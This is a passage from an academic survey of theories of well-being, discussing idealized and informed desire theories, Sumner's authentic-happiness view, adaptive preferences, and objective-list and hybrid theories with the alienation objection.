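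In later work Rosati proposed a repair, which Sobel describes as a two-tier theory. It counts the desires a person would have under improved conditions, but only if the person accepts those conditions as authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Yet in reply to a later critic, Rosati wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

### Choosing the procedure

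On the two-tier theory, people's attitudes help determine how their attitudes should be corrected. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined how far that can go. He writes about value in general, but the problem he raises also applies to well-being. If a person's corrected attitudes determine what is good for her, something has to determine which changes count as corrections, since drugs, blows to the head and brainwashing also change what people want. Carlsmith considers three ways to specify the right procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, and by the attitudes she would have once idealized.

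Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that works for everyone, whatever they think of it. It easily handles plain factual errors, such as a man's devotion to a robot he takes for a puppy. But Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would be far more than a well-read version of a person. He imagines a descendant of himself, galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him his ideal world, where light bounces in complicated patterns among tiny mirrored machines that are computing something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but when asked whether it is conscious, he says the nearest short answer is no.

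Carlsmith could instead create a world of puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same procedure, but he can't tell from this whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply gone wrong. Nor can he find out by checking whether galaxy Joe has kept Carlsmith's values, because on this theory Carlsmith's values are whatever the procedure produces. The difficulty is more obvious with simpler creatures. Nobody deciding whether to put down an old dog would consult a vastly more intelligent version of the dog.

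Carlsmith's example of the novel is less far-fetched. Suppose that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and a committed altruist learns that it would do the same to him. The novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, so an adviser with full information would presumably have read it. Does it show its readers a better way to live, or does it brainwash them? The altruist already knows that he would take the first view after reading it, but that doesn't tell him which view is right.

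A rule against any influence that would have worked whatever its content was would exclude a hypnotist who can make people believe anything. It might not exclude the novel, which may work because of what is in it. It would also wrongly exclude people's love of their hometowns, since the same process would have attached them equally to a different town. The order in which someone learns things may matter too. A person who reads the novel first and then meets many needy people could end up with different values from someone who did the same in reverse order.

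One option is to let the altruist decide whether the procedure includes the novel. This approach relies on a person's actual attitudes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating what you would want if you were "more the person you wished you were" partly takes it. Carlsmith sees three difficulties. First, people are as conflicted about how to make up their minds as about anything else. Second, the approach gives some attitudes power over others without explaining why. If a woman spitefully wants her colleague to fail and also wishes she didn't, it isn't obvious that the second desire should win just because it is about the first. Third, the approach leaves no way to correct a person's attitudes about procedure. Someone might endorse a way of thinking that locked in his present mistakes, and the theory would give no grounds for criticizing him.

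Saying that he wouldn't endorse it if he were better informed is circular, because we need a procedure to find out which procedure he would choose after idealization. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. We could require only that a procedure's own results approve of it, but that is too easy to satisfy, since successful brainwashing leaves its victim grateful. Checking each step with a further procedure doesn't help either, because the check could also be mistaken. If ten copies of a person reflecting for a thousand years seems a good standard, a hundred copies reflecting for a million years seems better, and there is no natural place to stop.

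Carlsmith takes two replies seriously. The first is that all reasonable procedures might give much the same result, but nobody knows whether they would, and his examples give some reason to doubt it. The second is that perhaps we can live with vagueness, as we do in saying who is bald. Hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would want to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if his possible advisers disagreed about much else. This second reply is enough for the man at the river, since any adviser who knew about the pollution would tell him not to drink, but it doesn't help the altruist with the novel. Carlsmith concludes that the altruist has to choose which of his possible selves to listen to, and that in choosing he partly creates his values instead of discovering them. An opponent could fairly object that this leaves the final decision to the person's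 actual attitudes, which the view was meant to correct.

### A more modest version

Fumagalli thinks that much of this criticism is aimed at the wrong theory. He separates ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which she is able to form from accurate information and considered judgment about her options and circumstances. Informed preferences may rest on incomplete information and may even be partly inconsistent. He accepts that the ideal version is untenable, and assigns the objections of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb to it in a footnote. His paper defends the informed version against five other objections, mostly from economists and philosophers of science:

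- Robert Sugden and others object that there is no perfectly rational agent inside each person whose preferences we could uncover by removing errors. Fumagalli replies that the theory can state which preferences meet its conditions without supposing that there is one.
- Critics also doubt that economists can work out what people's informed preferences are. He replies that they often can, at least roughly. If a person will pay different amounts for the same thing depending on how someone describes it, the highest and lowest amounts still give a range.
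- Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman deny that preferring something makes it good for a person, however well informed she is. Fumagalli answers that informed preferences can plausibly constitute well-being, that many cases are uncontroversial, and that rival theories have their own disputed cases.
- Some object that "preference" has several meanings, from a pattern of choices to a mental attitude. He thinks that different meanings may suit different purposes.
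- Others want to replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires. He points out that desire theorists face the same question about whether to count actual or informed desires.

The objection from Kraut and Hausman matters most for whether endorsement can make a thing good, and Fumagalli's answer to it is his least satisfying. He replies that other theories have disputed cases too, but that is no reason to believe this one. He also defends the information condition on the ground that satisfying well-informed preferences "tends to yield individuals higher welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones. But if well-being consists in satisfying informed preferences, this could not be only a tendency. A tendency suggests that the preferences track some other measure of well-being, as in Enoch's watch example. Fumagalli may only mean that misinformed people often fail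 to achieve their own goals, which is true, but Heathwood's simple theory already explains it.

The modest version avoids the first-kiss problem and never requires anyone to defer to galaxy Joe, but someone has to say how much information is enough. Fumagalli allows the standard to vary with the person and the choice. That is sensible when a doctor is explaining an operation to a patient, but the altruist still wouldn't know whether to read the novel.

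His two conditions, accurate information and some consistency, also fail to exclude some preferences that many people would question. A woman whose parents taught her from childhood to put her brothers first may know exactly what her life is like and what else she could do with it, have perfectly consistent preferences, and still want nothing more for herself.

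## The view that endorsement must be informed and your own

The informed-endorsement view has to take as given the preferences of the woman who puts her brothers first. Sumner's life-satisfaction theory, the authentic-endorsement view, adds a further test. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that well-being consists in authentic happiness, which means satisfaction with one's life that is both informed (the information condition) and one's own (the autonomy condition). Unlike Railton, Sumner starts from the satisfaction a person actually has and asks whether anything disqualifies it.

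A person is happy in Sumner's sense when she judges that her life measures up to her standards and also feels fulfilled by it. This is different from having as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, repeats Sumner's example of Sigmund Freud, who took only aspirin while dying of cancer because stronger drugs stopped him from thinking clearly. Sumner denies that Freud made a mistake about his own good. A person can also be satisfied with part of her life, and Mathison thinks it is wrong to read Sumner as interested only in judgments of the whole.

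Sumner holds that nothing makes a person better or worse off unless it enters her experience. Small children and animals can't assess their lives, so the conditions that endorsement be informed and one's own don't apply to them. The capacity to enjoy and suffer is enough for them to be better or worse off.

### Which mistakes matter

If a woman has misread the circumstances of her life, Sumner says, it is unclear "whether or not she is endorsing her life as it really is". But he does not require all her beliefs to be true. On his view, a fact matters if learning it would change her own assessment of her life, and she is informed enough when no further fact would change it. A man who loves his bed doesn't need to know about the dust mites in it unless knowing would make him think worse of his nights.

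Sumner rejects stricter rules for the same reason. Mathison reports that Sumner was religious as a young man and lost his faith, but did not conclude that his happiness as a believer had been worthless. A rule that discounted all happiness based on false beliefs would have required that conclusion. Sumner asks what right anyone has to dismiss "the solace someone else finds in a comforting fantasy".

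### The deceived businessman's two answers

On Sumner's theory, whether the deceived businessman's life went well depends on how he would have reacted to the truth about his family and his partner, even though he never finds out. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) describes two possible reactions. The businessman might say that his life had been a farce and had not gone well at all, in which case his happiness during the deception was not well-being. Or he might say that they had cheated him but his life was great anyway, in which case it did go well. Sumner says there is "no right answer" to how he should react.

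Petersen suspects that fewer readers would deny the businessman's well-being if they knew he preferred not to be told. He also gives a case in which Sumner's view affects what other people should do. You have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. You dislike the first and would go only to avoid a bad conscience, but he would believe you had come out of affection and be very happy. The second knows how you feel about him and would enjoy the visit a little. On Sumner's view, the first man's happiness is not well-being if he would reject the visit on learning the truth. Sumner also believes that well-being is all that matters morally, so only the second man's slight enjoyment can count in favor of a visit. Petersen finds this hard to accept. Sumner could allow inauthentic happiness to count for something, but then being informed would no longer be necessary for well-being.

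It is also unclear how much well-being a deceived person loses. Mathison takes Sumner to lower it to what it would be if the person knew the truth. He imagines the businessman discovering everything and telling a bartender, who replies that he is no worse off than yesterday, when he was cheerful. On this reading the bartender is right, which is hard to believe. Sumner told Mathison that the adjustment also works upward. Suppose an Olympic athlete is pleased to have come fourth, unaware that officials are about to disqualify the three ahead of her for doping. With the upward adjustment, she already has the well-being of a champion, though not yet the happiness. Mathison suggests adjusting only halfway, which makes both results less extreme but still leaves the athlete better off than she feels.

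On the other reading, failing the test only stops the happiness from counting toward well-being. The businessman then has no well-being before he finds out and is miserable afterward, so the bartender is wrong. This reading fits better with Sumner's claim that everything good or bad for a person must enter her experience. Experience can be necessary for well-being without being sufficient, so a hidden fact can stop happiness from counting.

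However, on Sumner's account, a hidden fact can only discount happiness that a person already has. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010) assumes that a rape leaves a woman worse off even if she never learns of it. Sumner can say that some of her happiness no longer counts, but if she was already miserable for other reasons, she had no happiness to discount, and his theory implies that the rape did not make her worse off. He could instead lower her well-being to what it would be if she knew, but then something she never experiences would make her worse off, which he denies is possible.

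### The toy gun

Both conditions are meant to stop us from overrating the lives of people who are happy for bad reasons, but they have stranger results when applied to unhappiness. Petersen imagines that a man stops you in the street, points a gun at your head and says he will fire after counting to ten. You have never felt worse. At ten he walks away. The gun was a toy, and if you had known, you would have run. Your terror depended on a false belief about something that clearly mattered to you, so Petersen concludes that on Sumner's theory we cannot say you were badly off while it lasted.

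Sumner has a reply. If you had known at the time that the gun was a toy, you would not have been terrified. But Sumner asks the businessman what he would say looking back, and most people who learned about the toy afterward would still call those ten seconds dreadful, so on this reading the terror counts. Petersen allows that you could decide this later, but he objects that until you learned the facts you would not know whether you had been badly off. That is acceptable in the case of the businessman, which is supposed to show that people can be wrong about how their lives are going, but it is much odder in the case of someone with a gun to his head. And if one victim laughs it off when he hears about the toy, it seems wrong to conclude that his ten seconds were not bad for him.

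Mathison gives a less dramatic example. Frank loves Jim, believes that Jim doesn't love him, and becomes seriously depressed. In fact Jim loves him, and Frank would be overjoyed to know it. Mathison thinks that until Frank finds out, he is exactly as badly off as he would be if Jim didn't love him. He proposes dropping both conditions for ill-being, so that happiness has to be authentic to count in a person's favor, but misery counts against her whatever its source. Sumner already accepts part of this, since he grants that illusion makes physical pain no less bad.

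This seems the best repair, but it must explain why being wrong about the facts matters for satisfaction and not for suffering. Sumner wanted people to be assessing their real lives, and neither Frank nor the businessman is doing that. A defender could say that being satisfied with your life means judging it favorably, and that this judgment is worth little if you have the facts wrong, whereas suffering is bad because of how it feels. Sumner wrote in 1996 that extending his theory to unhappiness was straightforward, but according to Mathison he has since come to think it more complicated.

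### Which later self decides

Suppose the businessman learns the truth at sixty and calls the preceding years a farce. At seventy-five he knows the same facts, but his values have changed, and he says they were good years after all. He is informed and autonomous both times. Petersen points out that Sumner doesn't say which assessment has authority. If it is always the latest one, the man's well-being at fifty can keep changing for as long as he lives.

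A defender could avoid this by using the values the person held during the period being judged. We would ask what the man would have said about his life at fifty if he had known the facts but kept the values he had then. His later remarks would be evidence about this but would not settle it. Sumner would then have to give up the idea that people decide in retrospect how well off they were. He might not want to, because he objects to others dictating how much a person's errors should matter to her.

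*Authentic Happiness* (2010) distinguishes extreme from moderate forms of subjectivism and argues that Sumner's description of the conditions of authenticity commits him to an extreme form. This charge is easy to understand, given the businessman's freedom to revise his past. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* considers several versions of the information condition and claims that Sumner's own arguments support a slightly but significantly different theory.

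### Why the contented poor need a second condition

In 1987 the economist Amartya Sen described people who have learned to live with very little, among them "the hopeless beggar, the precarious landless labourer, the dominated housewife". They may take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering to survive. Sen thought it would be a serious ethical mistake to infer from this that they had lost little.

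Philosophers say that such people have adaptive preferences, meaning that they have come to want less, or different things, because their options are poor. Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox misjudges the grapes, but a laborer who no longer wants land may have made no such error. He may know exactly how landowners live and still, after years without hope, think his own life is good enough. The information condition would then give no reason to discount his satisfaction.

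Sumner's explanation is that these people "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". On his view, satisfaction counts only if the standards behind it are not the product of indoctrination, coercion or exploitation. He resists the alternative explanation, that the laborer's standards are too low, by asking who would be entitled to decide that, and suggests philosopher kings as one unappealing answer. Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, replies that if there are objective standards, anyone who knows them can apply them, and need not tell the person concerned the result.

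A person can in effect waive the information condition by not minding if she is deceived. Mathison explains that the autonomy condition can't be waived in this way, because an indoctrinated woman who says that indoctrination doesn't bother her may be saying so because she was indoctrinated. So nobody can find out by asking her how far to correct her assessment. Sumner confirmed to Mathison that in such cases the theory leaves the person's level of well-being "undefined".

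This is a disappointing answer to Sen, who argued that the laborer is badly off. The theory implies only that we can't tell this from his own report. The same problem arises with the man whose drinking water gave him a passion for television. He did not form his new standards himself, so his satisfaction doesn't count, but we can't conclude from the theory that he is worse off than before. Mathison adds that Sumner himself requires any theory of well-being to cover every case.

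Dropping the autonomy condition for unhappiness helps only with people who feel unhappy. Mathison describes George, who was cheerful until he joined a cult whose leader taught him that life is nasty and the world is about to end. George is now miserable, and without the condition we can say that this is bad for him. The contented laborer isn't miserable, so the change doesn't help with his case. Mathison objects to asking how satisfied the laborer would be if he had formed his own values, because someone would have to guess what those values would have been, which is the kind of presumption Sumner wanted to avoid.

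### Testing where a value came from

Sumner leaves the exact meaning of autonomy open, but he favors something like a test that John Christman proposed in 1991. A value is a person's own if she would not have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to the process, in conditions that allowed her to reflect. The test suits a subjectivist because it relies on the person's judgment of her upbringing. Under this test, people can also autonomously value obedience, provided they came to value it in a way they would accept.

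An example in Hawkins's *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* suggests why such a test might work. In the 2005 film *Water*, set in the 1930s, Hindu widows live in poverty and isolation because they believe their religion demands it. A young man tells one of them, Shakuntala, that the rules exist to save families the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she is helping a child widow escape.

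Hawkins then describes a case in which the test fails. A girl's loving parents bring her up to serve men. They forbid her to speak to neighbors who think differently, and they send her to a school that punishes girls for thinking independently. As an adult she eats less than she needs so that the men can eat their fill, and she is tired, lonely and sad. Hawkins thinks she might well not have resisted her education even if she had stopped to reflect on it. To object to one-sided teaching, a person must already value hearing the other side, and this girl trusted her parents and teachers. So her values pass the test. In *Happiness*, Badhwar similarly complains that Sumner's theory as a whole counts even clear examples of inauthentic people as authentic.

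Christman could answer that the woman's values are hers if she would still accept them after thinking about where they came from. Hawkins doesn't need to dispute this, because the woman's choices still seem bad for her even if the values behind them are her own. Hawkins also retells the story without the school or the ban on talking to neighbors. In this version, the parents believe in female subservience and their daughter picks up the belief from them, as children pick up most things. A stricter test that counted this upbringing as oppressive would also have to count much ordinary upbringing as oppressive.

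### Celie and the horizon problem

People may be unable to see their own lives for what they are, which Hawkins calls the "horizon problem". Her main example is Celie, from Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*. Celie is abused as a child, and her stepfather then makes her marry a man who beats her, works her like a slave and tells her that she is stupid and ugly. She puts up with this for years and leaves only after getting to know two women who refuse to accept such treatment.

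Celie is not satisfied with her life, so Sumner's theory doesn't imply that she is doing well. But she probably rates her life much higher than she should, because she thinks someone like her can't expect much. She already knows that women can leave their husbands. With full information, she would also know that she is intelligent and a talented seamstress, and that many people could love her. Hawkins doubts that this would be enough. A sense of worthlessness is partly a feeling, and it often persists after people learn that the beliefs behind it were false, which is why talented people can spend years in therapy for low self-esteem. Even if Celie saw that other women's lives were happier, she might not think such a life was for her.

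Asking where the attitude came from may not help either. The younger Celie might have resisted it if she had understood that it came from her husband's abuse, but that depends on whether she had enough self-respect at the time. Other people acquire low self-esteem without any abuse or indoctrination. Hawkins mentions a temperament that makes some people feel rejection unusually keenly. She retells the story of Quoyle, another fictional character, to show how someone with that temperament could lose his self-respect in an ordinary if unencouraging family. His low opinion of himself would be as much his own as anything else about him.

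Sumner could require a reasonable level of self-esteem in addition to information and autonomy. Almost everyone would agree that Celie has too little. But people judge whether someone has enough self-esteem largely by looking at her choices. To call those choices bad for her, they already need a view of what is good for her, which is what a subjectivist wanted the theory to provide.

### What a defender can give up

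Sumner's theory has another way to handle these cases besides its two conditions. For Sumner, happiness includes feeling fulfilled, and the wife who goes hungry feels lonely and sad, whatever she thinks a woman's life should be, so she is not happy in his sense. Hawkins answers that feelings adapt too, since a person's sense of how good she can expect to feel depends on how she has felt before. This is plausible, but it shows only that the wife may underrate her unhappiness, not that she is happy.

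Valerie Tiberius and Alicia Hall's life-satisfaction theory, as Badhwar reports it, requires that the values behind a person's satisfaction suit her emotional nature and that she would keep them after learning more about them and about herself. The wife's belief in subservience could fail this test if living by it always made her sad, even if its origins would never lead her to reject it.

Hawkins recommends a larger change. Subjectivists have usually required that a person be able to accept, from her current perspective, the standard by which they correct her attitudes. Hawkins would drop this requirement but keep the one that a good life must seem good to the person while she lives it, which preserves much of the alienation constraint. She would allow that a bad life need not seem bad to the person living it. The hungry wife can't now see that a healthier and less dominated life would be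 better for her, but she would see it if she were living that life with values that fitted it.

This works well for someone who is suffering. But suppose the wife is well fed, rested and cheerful, and still lives entirely for her husband. Her life already seems good to her. A more independent life would too, once she had the values to go with it, so the theory must include a way to compare the two lives. If the comparison is based on how satisfied she would be in each, and she would be equally satisfied, the theory gives no reason to think independence would be better for her.

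## The view that you can be wrong whatever you endorse

An objectivist has a reason to think independence would be better for the cheerful wife. If thinking for yourself is good for you whatever your attitude to it, she lacks something good even though she is content. The objectivist can say this without asking what she would want if she knew everything, or whether she would have resisted her upbringing.

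The case of the man whose drinking water gave him a passion for television supports objectivism even more strongly. None of the subjectivist theories clearly implies that the change left him worse off. An objectivist who counts knowledge and friendship as goods can say that it did, because he used to have more of both. That judgment is the same whether polluted water, a cult or several dull winters changed him.

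Many objectivist theories list basic goods, such as accomplishment, health, friendship, knowledge, pleasure and the experience of beauty. As William Lauinger explains in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, these theories hold that every item on the list is good for every human being, but that different things count as instances of it for different people. For example, learning to walk is an accomplishment for a baby but not for her mother.

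Lauinger also doubts that information would remove every bad desire. A member of the Ku Klux Klan may want black people to suffer because he believes false things about them, and learning the facts might then remove the desire. But if his parents taught him early on that black people are inferior, his error is about value, and he could know every ordinary fact and still want them to suffer. An objectivist can say that their suffering isn't good for him without predicting what he would want if informed, because other people's suffering isn't on the objectivist's list of goods.

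But objectivists have to explain why a thing belongs on their list of goods. Desire theorists can say that friendship and knowledge both benefit people because people want them, whereas a bare list doesn't explain why either does.

### Happiness in a worthwhile life

In her 2014 book on well-being, Badhwar defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life, and argues that this is the most complete and choiceworthy good a person can have. A worthwhile life requires an understanding of the important aspects of one's own life and of human life in general. It also requires autonomy, the disposition to think for oneself about important matters, and reality-orientation, the disposition to seek the truth about them and live accordingly. Great misfortune can make a worthwhile life unhappy, and people with bad values can be happy, so neither happiness nor worth is enough for well-being on its own.

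This account applies easily to the earlier cases. The deceived businessman may have had both traits, since skilled liars can fool even a man who seeks the truth, but he did not understand the most important facts about his own life. The guilty man in his miserable job isn't happy, so he lacks well-being whether or not the job is worthwhile. The cheerful wife is happy, but if she takes her husband's view on everything that matters, she isn't autonomous.

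Sumner's autonomy condition concerned where a person's values came from, which made it hard to apply to a girl who had simply picked up her parents' beliefs. Badhwar's condition concerns how the person thinks now. However, a woman might think hard for herself and still decide to live entirely for her husband. To say she is wrong, Badhwar would have to argue that she has misunderstood something important, such as her own worth.

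On Badhwar's view, a person has well-being only if he has good values, approves of them and enjoys living by them. Someone with bad values therefore lacks well-being even if he approves of them and enjoys living by them. So Feldman's terrorist is not thriving, and neither is a conscientious doctor who hates her life.

Badhwar rejects Sumner's argument that no objective standard for well-being is possible. Sumner argued that a standard requiring a life to be good for the person living it would be circular, and that virtue or human excellence would be the wrong standard because a very virtuous person can be miserable. Badhwar replies that this shows only that virtue isn't sufficient for well-being, and that it could still be necessary. She also denies that measuring well-being by autonomy and reality-orientation is circular, because these standards are informative.

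Her reply is correct, but she still has to show that a worthwhile life is better for the person who lives it. Her positive argument starts from the idea of an individual's highest good, a life both supremely desirable and worthwhile. A subjectivist can agree that this is a fine ideal but say that it combines well-being with something else, as Heathwood does when he puts excellence on a separate scale from well-being.

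Ferkany (2012), in *The objectivity of wellbeing*, gives a different reason to resist that separation. He argues that a person's well-being seems to depend on both how well she is doing and how well things are going for her, and that two powerful subjectivist theories fail to account for this. The businessman felt fine, but his family and firm were going badly for him, and it is natural to call this his own misfortune.

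Critics also complain that objective theories are elitist. Badhwar agrees that theories requiring great intellectual or cultural achievement are elitist, but denies that hers is. She thinks that everyone capable of well-being has some capacity for autonomy and reality-orientation. Some people have more than others, but people also differ in natural cheerfulness, and nobody concludes from this that happiness has no part in well-being. Her theory also leaves room for many kinds of life. Aristotle thought that nobody would freely choose manual labor, whereas Badhwar wants each person to look for worthwhile pursuits that suit their own nature.

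### Things that are both worthwhile and wanted

Hybrid theories make each benefit depend partly on the person's attitude. Lauinger's version, the desire-objectivism theory, holds that health, friendship and the other basic goods have objective value, but that this alone does not make them good for any particular person. Friendship becomes part of a woman's well-being if and only if she desires it for its own sake. A particular thing benefits her if it is an instance of a basic good and satisfies her desire either for that thing or for the basic good. If she wants to experience beauty, a beautiful song she has never heard of can be good for her.

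Ronald Dworkin defended a similar requirement in his Tanner lecture *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), arguing that nothing contributes to the value of a person's life unless the person endorses it. Other people's love adds little to a misanthrope's life if he thinks it worthless, even if many people love him. But Dworkin did not think endorsement was enough, because people can be mistaken about what makes a life good.

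These theories disagree about someone who endorses nothing worthwhile. Suppose the man who counts blades of grass cares about nothing else, though he is healthy and has kind neighbors. On a pure list theory, his health and his neighbors' friendship are good for him anyway. On Dworkin's view, they add nothing to his life while he doesn't endorse them, and endorsing the counting doesn't make it worthwhile. Lauinger's theory also excludes health and friendship, but it treats pleasure as a basic good, so the man benefits from enjoying his counting if he wants pleasure for its own sake. Badhwar would deny that he has well-being unless counting grass can be a worthwhile goal.

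Many objectivists think that hybrid theories understate how bad such a person's life is. David Brink holds that a simple, one-dimensional life is very bad for anyone with normal capacities. He thinks her life is even worse if she would still choose it after ideal deliberation.

Lauinger replies that hardly anyone lacks the relevant desires. If a man takes the subway to a museum to see beautiful paintings, and on another day flies to the mountains to see their beauty, the best explanation is that he has a general, stable desire to experience beauty, although he may seldom notice it. Lauinger thinks that people who seem not to want a basic good usually do want it. A recluse may want friends but fear that they will hurt her. A depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish something but expect to fail. He also argues that people with anorexia want to be healthy, and that their illness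 comes from a competing desire to be thin and from distorted beliefs. In the very rare cases where a desire is missing, he thinks we lack sufficient reason to say that the good is part of the person's well-being.

This helps the hybrid theory handle cases of servility. The cheerful wife presumably wants knowledge, friendship and accomplishment in this general way, so a life with more of them would be better for her by a standard that is partly her own. But it also weakens the theory's protection against alienation. Henry, who studied insects from a textbook because knowledge was on a philosopher's list, presumably also has a general desire for knowledge. If facts about insects count as knowledge, Lauinger's theory seems to imply that Henry benefited from learning them, although they never interested him. Lauinger could reply that such facts are too trivial to count, but the same problem would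 arise if Henry had studied cosmology and found it just as boring.

Wall and Sobel (2020), in *A robust hybrid theory of well-being*, make the opposite complaint, that many hybrid theories give people's attitudes too small a role. If every benefit has to be objectively worthwhile, it is hard to explain why someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate is better off with vanilla. They favor a hybrid theory with a larger subjective part, in which it matters whether something engages the person, but not every benefit has to.

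It is debatable whether such a theory is still objectivist. Wall and Sobel (2025) propose in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* that a theory is subjectivist to the extent that it bases well-being on "warrantless attitudes". A taste for vanilla seems to be one, since nothing about vanilla requires anyone to like it. They argue that where one draws the line between subjectivist and objectivist theories affects which theories the classic objections apply to.

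### Goods that leave their owner cold

The main objection to objectivism is that it allows a thing to be good for someone who is completely indifferent to it. John Finnis accepted this implication in 1980, writing that taking part in a basic good can be "emotionally dry, subjectively unsatisfying" and still be good as far as it goes. On his view, if Henry's knowledge is an instance of a basic good, Henry gained something.

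Lauinger points out that when people tell each other that something is good for them whether they like it or not, they are usually talking about means. A patient may hate her medicine but want to be healthy, and an athlete may hate training but want to win.

Henry is an easy case for the critics, because few readers care about insects either. Suppose instead that a woman is so depressed one winter that she feels nothing in response to her children's love. It is harder to believe that their love does her no good until spring. A subjectivist can answer that she still wants it, or that she would respond to it if she were well. But then something can be good for her without engaging her now, and the subjectivist needs to say what kind of connection it must have to her.

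Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, finds four different requirements in what philosophers write about this connection, which they often call resonance:

- What is good for a person must fit her. Alwood finds this plausible, but too metaphorical to count against objectivism.
- It must be good by her own authority. Objectivists deny this from the start, so it can't serve as an argument against them.
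- She must not be alienated from it, which means roughly being cut off from something she should be more closely involved with.
- It must not leave her emotionally cold.

Alwood argues that every theory has to reject the third requirement. He imagines John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John has ordinary desires, and some of them are satisfied. The desire theory implies that this benefits him, but he denies it. If he makes this mistake systematically, and his emotions also fail to track what benefits him, he is alienated from his own good even though it consists in satisfying his own desires. The same could happen on any theory, because people can always hold a mistaken view of well-being.

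Subjectivists can reply that John isn't completely alienated, because he does want these things. Alwood grants that nothing may be good for a person who is completely alienated from it. But hedonists can accept this too, including those who think pleasure is a felt quality that is good for people whatever their attitudes to it. Someone who feels pleasure isn't completely alienated from it, even if she was trying to avoid it. *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?* similarly concludes that subjectivism violates the resonance requirement if we interpret it broadly. Subjectivism can meet a narrower version, but it still allows a good deal of alienation, and objective forms of hedonism can meet that version too.

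Alwood accepts the fourth requirement and takes it to mean that nothing is good for a person unless she has some positive feeling about it. This excludes Finnis's dry goods. It also excludes the simple desire theory, since a person's wish can come true without her feeling anything, and Railton's theory, since she may never feel anything about what an ideal adviser wants for her. *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* (2023) also defends a requirement of emotional engagement and argues that it rules out several well-known theories.

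This defense makes it harder for an objectivist to explain why delusion and servility are bad for people. Alwood applies the requirement to harm too, so nothing can make the cheerful wife worse off unless it makes her feel worse. A hybrid theory partly solves this problem. If people benefit only from enjoying worthwhile things, she would gain more from an independent life that she enjoyed equally, although her present life does her no harm. This works if each benefit only has to come with some good feeling. But if one life can't be better than another unless it also feels better, the two lives are equally good for her.

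*The Power of Belief* suggests another defense for objectivists. It argues that a thing resonates with a person if she believes it is good for her, and that anyone who was fully informed and reasoned well would form true beliefs about her well-being. Objective goods would then resonate with her under Railton's conditions. But believing that something is good for you can be a very weak connection to it. Eva, in Pallies's example, believed that walking through the park was good for her but took no pleasure in it, and critics of objectivism would probably say that she is the sort of person they had in mind.

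Dorsey (2017), in *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, defends the resonance requirement but admits that philosophers have given little reason to believe it. He argues partly from what it means to be a valuer and from the special relationship valuers have to what they value. Kelley (2021) explains in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* that Dorsey thinks a person values something if and only if she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is basically good for her. This gives people's judgment a large role in determining their good. But an objectivist can accept this special relationship and still ask why someone must value a thing to benefit from it. Babies, for example, benefit from warmth and company long before they can form beliefs about what is good for them.

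*Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) argues that nobody has satisfactorily stated the idea at the heart of subjectivism, that a person's good must fit her or not be alien to her. To support subjectivism, a statement of this idea would have to be distinct from subjectivism, exclusive to it and explicit, and the article argues that none meets all three criteria. Alwood's list shows how hard this is. The requirement of authority is hardly distinct from subjectivism, many objectivists can accept the requirement of feeling, and "fit" isn't explicit. So the alienation objection is a good reason to doubt that Henry gained anything from his textbook, but a weak reason to think that people's attitudes determine what is good for them.

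### What is good for someone and who may decide it

Badhwar argues that even if people can be wrong about their own good whatever they endorse, it doesn't follow that those who know better should take charge of their lives, because a theory of well-being doesn't imply that anyone should promote other people's well-being, let alone by force. Only an ethical theory can imply that, and a sensible one will include a warning against meddling. Even when we ought to help someone, we can often do so by supporting her in her own permissible aims. Badhwar also thinks that the state should take no stand on which conception of well-being is correct.

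She adds that imposing good values on people would usually be self-defeating, because people benefit from such values only if they find them attractive enough to adopt as their own. We can't force people to think for themselves. We can only set an example, try to persuade them, and encourage conditions in which they are likely to start doing so. Similarly, on Dworkin's view, forcing someone to lead a life she doesn't endorse doesn't make her life better. He recognized that she might come to approve of it later, but he did not count her approval if the pressure had damaged her ability to reflect on the change.

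This argument is weaker when the aim is to prevent harm. A stranger who knocks the cup out of the thirsty man's hand at the river makes him better off, even if the man never learns why and resents it. The simple desire theory implies this too, so objectivism isn't the only view open to the charge of paternalism. Any theory on which people make mistakes implies that interfering would sometimes benefit them, and a subjectivist who objects to interfering needs a separate moral principle about who may decide.

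Objectivists can accept the same principle. An essay on homosexuality and the law in The New York Review of Books points out that a liberal could in principle think one way of life less worthwhile than another and still hold that the government should not enforce this view. The cheerful wife's sister might likewise think the wife is missing a great deal, tell her so, and still leave the decision to her.

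## Whether satisfaction built on false beliefs benefits anyone

Unlike the cheerful wife, who may have all her facts right, the deceived businessman is content only because he believes something false. Sumner leaves it to him to judge whether his happiness counted. But a false belief can affect a want in at least three ways, with different consequences for the person's well-being.

### Three ways to be wrong about what you want

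Some false beliefs are about means, like that of the man at the polluted river. On the simple desire theory, such a mistake is bad for a person only because of what it causes or prevents.

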